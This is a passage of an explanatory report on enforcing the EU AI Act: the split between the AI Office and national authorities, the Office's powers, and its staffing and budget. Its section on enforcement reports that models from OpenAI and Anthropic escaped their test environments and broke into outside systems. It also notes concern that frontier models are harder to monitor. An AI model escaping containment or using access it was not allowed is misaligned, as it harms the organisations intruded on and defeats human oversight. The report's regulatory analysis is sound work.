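If a police force builds a program to assess the reliability of evidence and uses another company's model, a national authority (the data protection authority or an equally independent body) supervises the program, for the same reason as in the bank's case. The law is less clear if a model developer sells the police a program built on its own model. The exception mentions systems "provided by" police authorities, but here the developer is the provider. Read literally, the law has the AI Office supervise the developer and the national authority supervise the police force's use of the program.

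Some summaries describe a wider exception. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes it as covering systems "used by" police, border and financial authorities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a news item from the civil-society project CADE, also refers to systems used for law enforcement. On this reading, a national authority would supervise the developer as well as the police.

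There are arguments for both readings. The preamble supports AKOS's reading, because it explains that national authorities should stay responsible "where there is specific sectoral supervision". Under the literal reading, the police exception would also almost never apply, since hardly any police force trains its own general-purpose model. But the preamble cannot override the wording of an article. The legislators also provided for cases in which the AI Office needs access to a public authority's AI system, so they evidently expected it to have some role in the public sector.

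The reference to Article 74(6) adds to the confusion because that paragraph concerns only financial institutions. The reference probably limits only the last item in the list, as AKOS assumes. If it limited all three items, the exception would not cover the police at all. The Commission could clarify its view in guidance, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

In each of these cases, the AI Office supervises the general-purpose model itself. Responsibility for the AI system is divided as follows:

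| AI system | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises the organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | National authority |
| Start-up's chatbot on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Bank's own credit-scoring tool on another company's model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Police force's own tool on another company's model | Data protection authority or similar body | Data protection authority or similar body |
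| Police tool sold by the developer of its model | AI Office on the literal reading, national authority on AKOS's | National authority |
| AI feature of a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office if the platform itself is the user, otherwise a national authority |

### How many countries have named their authorities?

In the latest dated count, from 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had clearly designated the national authorities the Act requires, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). Designations were partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. In Austria, for example, a service desk at the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator was advising companies, but the government had not appointed a market surveillance authority. All 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can obtain documents from the authorities but do not enforce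 the Act.

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, and the Commission may open a formal infringement procedure against any country that missed the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* says each country must also name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact and give its authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The single point of contact matters more since the AI Omnibus, because national authorities must use it to send requests to the AI Office under Article 75(2a).

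*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an undated note by the law firm CMS, gives a much more favourable account. It reports that all member states have notified the Commission of their authorities, as required. Its total of about 2,000 averages 74 per country, so it must include many bodies that already supervise particular products or sectors.

The two accounts may differ because a government can send the Commission a list of authorities before its parliament has given them any powers. CMS's German example relies on a draft law that would make the Federal Network Agency the main authority. For a company or a person with a complaint, the June count is probably the better guide, because it shows whether they can tell which authority is responsible. But the count is almost six months old, and some countries may have caught up since. Member states were still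 reporting on the appointment of market surveillance authorities at the AI Board's November meeting.

Even a complete list of authorities would not show whether they can do the work. An authority can formally exist with only one or two officials, who also inspect electrical goods. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. It concludes that national enforcement is now a greater challenge to the EU's single market than national rules are.

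### Central or national supervision?

Central supervision makes most sense for chatbots like ChatGPT, where the same developer controls both the model and the product. When such a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the cause may be the model's training, the filters around it, or how the two interact. If different authorities examined each part, each might blame a part it did not supervise. The AI Office can examine the whole system and order one remedy for the entire EU.

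The preamble to the AI Omnibus adds that the Commission already supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and should handle their AI systems coherently. But the legislators let officials use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If it refuses, two teams in the same Commission department may each have to ask it for the same documents.

The slow start in many countries shows that the EU could not rely on 27 national authorities in 2026, but it is a weaker argument for permanent centralisation. These authorities will need to become competent anyway, because most AI systems remain their responsibility. If the most demanding cases all go to Brussels, governments may see less reason to hire specialists who could also help with the other cases.

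National authorities have a clear advantage where the harm depends on how an organisation uses AI. A financial supervisor can compare a scoring tool with the bank's other lending decisions, and a labour inspector can talk to the applicants a program rejected. Both know the local language and law, and people can reach them more easily than an office in Brussels. Governments also have constitutional reasons to keep policing and the courts under national supervision. The exceptions in Article 75 largely reflect these considerations, although the one for the police is badly drafted.

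Parliament's concern about inaction is the most serious objection to the final law. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Commission could decide on an AI system only after a national authority had acted. Now national authorities cannot act against OpenAI over ChatGPT, even if the AI Office does nothing. The Office may decline to act because it has more urgent cases, or because its superiors fear a dispute with a foreign government. It must give a national authority its reasons but need not publish them. A government could ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Office had failed to act, but the case would be hard to win because the Office has discretion over whether to investigate.

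Under EU competition law, national authorities may pursue a case under EU rules until the Commission opens its own proceedings, and then they must stop. A similar fallback for AI systems would have answered much of the Council presidency's worry about overlapping action. But before the Commission stepped in, companies could face investigations by several national authorities, each with its own view of what the law required.

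Few national authorities can currently examine a frontier chatbot in depth, so they might not have used a fallback often. But some infringements, such as a chatbot hiding that it is a machine, are easy to prove without specialist equipment. A capable national authority could have acted on these within weeks, whereas under the final law it may wait four months to learn whether the AI Office intends to act.

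## What can the AI Office do to a model provider, and what has it done so far?

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only the power to demand information, most visibly against OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems.

*Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets a market surveillance authority that needs help with a case ask the Commission to use these powers. Some of the Act's articles name the AI Office and others name the Commission. The difference has no legal effect, but it suggests which steps the Office's staff can take themselves and which need a formal decision.

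| Step | Article | Who acts | Main protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints | 89 | AI Office | A complaint must give facts and reasons |
| Qualified alert | 90 | Scientific panel sends it, AI Office decides on the response | A majority of the panel must agree |
| Structured dialogue | 91 to 93 | AI Office | The company can explain itself and offer commitments |
| Request for information | 91 | Commission | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
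| Evaluation | 92 | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board; the Commission requests access | The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| Corrective measures, up to withdrawal | 93 | Commission | The company can respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Fine | 101 | Commission | Preliminary findings, access to the file and full court review |

### Monitoring and complaints

The Office monitors whether providers obey the Act and follow any code of practice they have signed. It does much of this in "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explain how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The dialogues began in the year before the enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

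Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 89*, they must describe the facts, name the rules they think the model's provider broke and explain why. A start-up might complain, for example, that its supplier refuses to document what the model can and cannot do. The Commission must ask for the start-up's views before dropping a case it opened after such a complaint.

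Members of the public can also report suspected breaches in areas where the Office alone is responsible, and whistleblowers who work with AI providers have a separate confidential channel, as 高 reports. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable of the three, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a lab before it releases a model.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. A majority of the members, currently 31 of 60, must support the alert.

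*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it, and may ask for more information. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the case. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. It must, however, give reasons when it refuses a less important request from the panel, such as one for a company's documents. A request for documents needs the support of a third of the panel's members.

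According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission invited applications to the scientific panel in June 2025 and appointed its members on 1 June 2026. Enforcement began two months later. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

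The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 experts from other countries, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the maximum is 12. Charlotte Stix, who wrote the 2021 framework for AI institutions, is an Austrian member. Most members work at universities. Members serve two-year, renewable terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

Members are free from instructions. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The rule on contracts leaves room for judgement. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that there are few independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models, so hard cases seem likely.

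The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and can dismiss any member who no longer meets the conditions. The Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the Office has requested. A member who suspects that a model is dangerous may therefore have to gather the evidence unpaid and then persuade at least 30 other members to support the alert.

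### Dialogue and requests for information

The Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue before demanding information, access or corrective measures, but the provider has no right to one. In the dialogue, the Office can ask about internal tests and safeguards, and the provider can try to settle the matter early.

During a dialogue about corrective measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. A binding commitment could produce results much faster than a fine, which the company would probably challenge in court. But Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office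 is reluctant to confront them.

A request for information under Article 91 is the first step a provider cannot refuse without risking a fine. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Article 91 also requires each request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

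According to Mätzler, the Commission titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not reply.

### Evaluation with access to the model

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model to check whether the provider complies. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, without first putting all its questions to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board first, which gives national governments a chance to comment but not a veto. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation.

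Article 92 mentions access through an API (the connection that customers' software normally uses) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) less than two weeks before the powers began. The regulation specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have.

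What an evaluation can find depends on the testers' access. Through an API, testers see how a model responds, usually with the provider's filters in place. With the weights, they can study the model's internal workings and test it without those filters. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' work. Otherwise, the provider could collect the test questions and train the next version to pass them.

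The provider has some protection against misuse of this access. The Commission must specify in a decision which components it wants, on what conditions and by when. Outside experts must protect business secrets, and before appointing them the Commission must consider their contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection is grounds for removal only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails to meet the criteria.

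### Corrective measures and withdrawal

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. It can require the provider to comply with basic duties such as documentation, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to retrieve copies that users already have. Recalling a model would be practically impossible if its weights were already available to download.

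The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, the most drastic measure. Read literally, it requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer test that applies to every measure. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires the Commission to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

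According to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), providers also have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general market surveillance rules. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, but it can act sooner in an emergency.

The July 2026 implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the fastest way to stop a dangerous model, but it may be the easiest to challenge. Under the Act, the Commission was to lay down procedures for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission had given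 itself a new power. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under Article 93 and has only set out how to do so in an emergency.

### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for withholding information or access as for all other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding either.

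The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider receives the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, except the authorities' internal documents, if they agree not to share confidential material with their client.

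When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the provider's adherence to a code of practice and any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine, but each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. National governments have no vote on individual fines.

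### From the first requests to the threat of formal proceedings

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies received them. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their stricter duties, according to Mätzler. In May, Christoph had recommended that the Office question all signatories of the code of practice early, to find gaps before they became accepted practice.

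By then the Office had more urgent questions to ask because of two incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

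On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day about losses of control over AI models, and also discussed the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert.

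At a summit in Dublin a few days later, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office had first relied on documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily but judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This matches the approach the Commission had described before August, which was to seek cooperation first and use formal powers when cooperation fell short.

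According to further press reports that Uuk summarised in late November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the October requests or a later round.

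By 6 December, the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic nor fined any model provider. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

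### Did the Act apply to the Hugging Face intrusion?

The intrusion exposed a gap in the Office's mandate, because the Act mainly regulates models once a company has placed them on the EU market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes Article 2(6), which exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, and the preamble, which excludes models in "research, development and prototyping activities" before their release. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend its test to reach the outside world, so it is doubtful whether the exception for real-world conditions applies.

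Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. On this reading, a company that already sells one such model must also address the risks of developing the next.

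Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. Their main objection is that both incidents happened during tests. Article 55 may refer to development, but a provider can argue that it covers only models to which the Act applies, and that the Act does not apply to unreleased models. The reference to development would still have a purpose on this reading, because a company that releases a model would have to deal with risks that arose during its development.

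The answer may depend on how the company was using the model. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. The Act might therefore apply if OpenAI's engineers used an unreleased frontier model for their everyday programming, but probably not if they only tested it. This distinction is hard to draw in practice because a company may test a model and use it for everyday work in the same week.

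The timing of the intrusion is another obstacle to a fine. OpenAI's duties as a provider already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for the intrusion itself would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a weakness in the company's risk assessment had continued into August. A misleading answer to the October questions would be easier still to punish, because it would be a separate breach committed after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

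Legislators could close the gap by applying the duties on systemic risk as soon as a model reaches the computing threshold. Providers must already notify the Commission of these models, so the Office would not need to search for them. However, many providers train and test their models outside Europe. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, but it has a weaker claim to supervise a laboratory in California if the company never offers the model to Europeans.

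### Access to Mythos

Access became an issue with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, before the Commission could compel providers to grant it. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Pisonero Hernández as saying that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. In a written reply, Virkkunen described the Office's staff and said that from August 2026 companies would have to answer requests for information and, "where necessary", provide access to their models.

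Anthropic's offer was voluntary, so the company could decide who saw the model and on what terms. ENISA supports the Commission's department for digital policy, but it cannot order Anthropic to fix a problem. Under Article 92, the Commission can choose the evaluators itself and ask for much deeper access than a customer gets.

Virkkunen's answer holds for models on the EU market. But if a company showed a new model only to selected partners in other countries, it could argue that Article 92 did not yet apply. The EU would then depend on the company's cooperation again, when early access would be most useful for fixing weaknesses in European networks.

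### Pressure for stronger enforcement

Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained after the Hugging Face intrusion that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. He reportedly called on the Office to use its powers more actively. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the intrusion under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post. Benifei's complaint is strongest as a criticism of the rules, because a regulator without clear authority over tests will often hear about accidents from the company that caused them.

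In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers. They wanted the Commission to follow up its questions by using the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also asked governments to back an international AI board that Canada had proposed.

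The letter also criticised the Act for relying on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already allows the Office to check test results by examining a model, so meeting that part of the demand would take staff and equipment more than new legal powers. Checking how much computing power a company used in training is harder, because examining the finished model would not reliably reveal the figure. The Office would need records from the company or its data centres.

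According to the letter, developers had lost control of AI systems, which then attacked European IT systems. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU. It needs the answer to justify a severe measure, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market.

The Commission says publicly that it is already enforcing the Act. In Dublin, Virkkunen said it stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. She has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders and are likely to happen again. She says the Commission is therefore seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

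Four months without formal proceedings is not unusually slow for the Commission. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against X within months but did not fine any platform in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of competition cases. The AI Office also has to settle whether the AI Act covers tests, and if the Office decides too quickly, a court may overturn its decision.

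Delay is a bigger problem when the product changes so fast, because a provider might replace a model long before the Commission decides on a fine. The fine could still deter future breaches, but it would do nothing about the risk from the original model while people were using it. To address that risk, the Commission would have to rely on binding commitments or interim measures, and by early December it had used neither against OpenAI or Anthropic.

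## How was the AI Office staffed and funded?

In 2021 the Commission budgeted for about five people in its digital department to work on the AI Act. By June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, about half of them in the two units that enforce the Act. Parliament and the Council never set a staffing level. The Commission expanded the Office through its ordinary recruitment, largely on fixed-term contracts, and paid for much of that growth from a programme meant for other digital projects.

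### The estimate of 2021

The Commission attaches a financial statement to any proposal that affects the EU budget. The AI Act's statement, in EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024), set aside €760,000 a year from 2023 for staff in the Commission's digital department, a total of €3.8 million by the end of 2027. It set aside the same amount for staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor.

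The Commission put the average cost of a temporary employee at €152,000 a year in its statement that same year for the anti-money-laundering authority AMLA (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2021)421*, 2021). At that rate, €760,000 pays for exactly five people.

The Commission might have needed only five people to run the AI Board and rule on disputed national bans. In December 2023, negotiators also gave it the job of enforcing the rules for AI models, which made that estimate obsolete.

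### Should AI companies pay for their supervision?

Parliament's negotiators opposed the Spanish presidency's idea of charging model providers a fee, according to *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a summary of the October trilogue by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The summary gives no reason, but they may have worried that a regulator would come to depend on the companies it supervises, or that the fee would burden European developers.

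The EU already charges such a fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervising very large online platforms and search engines, then divides it among them, mainly according to their average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and the others make up the difference.

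Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because they set out the method for counting users, which should have been in a delegated act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

The DSA's formula would have been a poor way to charge AI developers. A company can release one of the world's most capable models and still make a loss because it spends so much on computing, and it would then pay nothing for its own supervision. Legislators could have avoided this by basing the fee on turnover, as they did for fines under the AI Act.

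Split among the world's largest AI companies, the fee could have been small. The European Commission's financial statement for the AI Omnibus implies a yearly cost of about €101,000 for a contract employee or seconded expert and €188,000 for a permanent official. At those rates, the 71 staff in the Office's two enforcement units in August 2026 would cost roughly €7 million to €13 million a year, not counting computers and outside contractors.

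The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The DSA's fee rules therefore cover OpenAI too, but the fee pays for supervision under the DSA, not for the AI Office's work on models.

### The plan for 100 staff

About a week after deciding to establish the Office, the Commission told national diplomats that it would need about 100 staff. It planned to recruit 80 people and transfer 20 from within the Commission, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, which is based on minutes of the meeting.

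The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, and the Commission acknowledged that the 2021 to 2027 budget contained no extra money for the Office. The Commission wanted to use funds from the Digital Europe Programme, which supports projects such as supercomputers and cybersecurity. Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how it would redistribute the money and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. Kroet reports that France objected to the timing because the governments had not yet formally approved the AI Act.

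The Office started with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The whole Digital Europe Programme was to receive €1 billion in 2026 alone (European Commission's *Questions and answers on Draft Annual Budget 2026*). The Office therefore took a small share of the programme, but because its money comes from there, hiring another investigator can leave less for the AI projects that the Office is also supposed to promote.

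### How the Office grew

The Commission began recruiting on 7 March 2024, with calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants (ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024)). Applicants had less than three weeks to respond. In July the European Commission (2024) asked national governments to lend it 20 experts, six in technology and the rest in law and policy. In December it advertised for its own legal and policy officers. It still described the March calls as "undergoing recruitment", more than eight months after their deadline (European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024)).

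That December the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people working on the Act within a year. By mid-2025 the Office had passed its original target of 100 staff, but that target covered the whole Office, not just enforcement.

| Date | Number of staff | Who they are | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 (planned) | Whole Office | Kroet |
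| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office, with about 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit | Stan |
| August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit and compliance unit together | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit | Uuk, citing the New York Times |

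In autumn 2025 the Office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Based on the figure for June 2026, it seems to have hired fewer people than planned or lost other staff.

The three counts of the safety unit are hard to reconcile exactly. The figure of over 40 comes from Virkkunen's written reply to Parliament, and Stan's lower figure dates from a few weeks later. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives only the combined total of 71, which would leave 35 people in the compliance unit if the safety unit had 36, but at most 30 if it had more than 40. Virkkunen may have included seconded experts or recruits who had not yet started, or a few people may have left over the summer. About 40 is a reasonable estimate.

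The EU started enforcing the Act with about twice as many people as the 36 officials reported in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. That figure covers only the safety unit, but the compliance unit also investigates companies. The item also reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the number from 36 to 160 by 2030.

### Six units and two vacant posts

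Only two of the Office's six units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", mainly implement and enforce the Act. The safety unit focuses on how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission lists the other units as "Excellence in AI and Robotics", "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", "AI for Societal Good" and "AI in Health and Life Science". The Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

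Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, said in August 2025 that at least three or four of its six units worked on policy and on funding research and innovation (CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025)). The Office's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people can examine a frontier model.

Sioli has worked for the Commission since 1997 and ran its directorate for AI and digital industry before taking over the Office. The other person mentioned for the job was Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, according to Kroet's *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved*. The Commission used its own procedures for management posts, so neither Parliament nor the Council had a vote on the appointment. Until the Act was final, two existing policy units and their managers did the Office's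 work.

The Commission found it harder to fill two posts that required scientific authority. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the Office for still having no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, after the rules on models had begun to apply, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. The Commission's page on the Office, updated after May 2026, lists the safety unit and the adviser's post but names no one in either role, so it does not show whether the Commission has since filled them.

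The safety unit did attract specialists at lower levels. According to Transformer, they include researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

### Contracts, pay and nationality

Most of the new specialists are contract agents, whom EU institutions hire when they have too few permanent officials with the right skills. They start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Seconded national experts come from governments and other public bodies, initially for a year. The Commission also employs temporary agents, including for "highly specialised tasks", according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer. Model evaluation fits that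 description well, but the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers technology specialists jobs as contract staff "for auxiliary tasks".

The six-year limit could become a problem in long cases, because the Commission has at least five years from a breach to impose a fine. An engineer who joined in late 2024 has to leave by late 2030, possibly before a case that began in 2026 ends. The Office would then lose someone who knows both the evidence and the company.

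Salaries in the Office's job advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who works on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI, where leading companies can pay technical staff millions. The Commission sets starting pay on a fixed scale based on previous experience, so a manager can't simply match a company's offer.

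Applicants must also be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general selection test. The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Canadian specialists unless they are also EU citizens. EU staff rules allow exceptions, but none appear in the 2026 call. The Office can consult some of these specialists through the scientific panel, but panel members cannot run a case day to day.

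Transformer also reports pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that there was a formal requirement and suspected an unspoken political preference. The 2026 vacancy notice supports this view, since it encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no jobs for them and states that selection will be on merit. A small preference matters more when there are few candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European AI specialists, and that many prefer to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris.

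Higher pay would not fix slow recruitment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision. The Commission could shorten its hiring procedures without changing the AI Act or moving the Office.

### More work before more staff

In its November 2025 financial statement for the AI Omnibus, the European Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts. It would fill 15 by moving existing staff and the other 38 with new recruits. The 15 included three people to set up an EU "sandbox", where companies can test new AI systems under supervision, and two to manage computer systems. The Commission admitted that its current staff were already fully occupied with the Act, so moving them would leave gaps elsewhere.

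Only five of the 53 posts were for officials, while 43 were for contract agents and five for seconded experts. The total cost through 2027 was €11.9 million, of which €9.9 million would come from the Digital Europe Programme. From 2028 the Office would need about €8.2 million a year. The Commission left empty the column for posts financed from fees. It argued that national governments would save money because they would no longer have to supervise these systems.

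The estimate is hard to check because the Commission did not forecast how many AI systems the 53 people would supervise. It referred to a "vast range" of systems and proposed to count them later as a measure of progress.

The Commission had budgeted for the extra contract agents and seconded experts to work for six months of 2026. But it didn't publish its call for about 40 contract agents until July 2026, the month the Omnibus entered into force, and it expected the jobs to become available during 2027. It was looking for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and people to organise investigations. The technical profiles covered ten fields, from computer chips to protecting model weights, so the Office may get only one or two new people in some of them.

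On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The figure matches the number of new posts in the financial statement, so it probably refers to planned jobs, most of which the Commission was still advertising.

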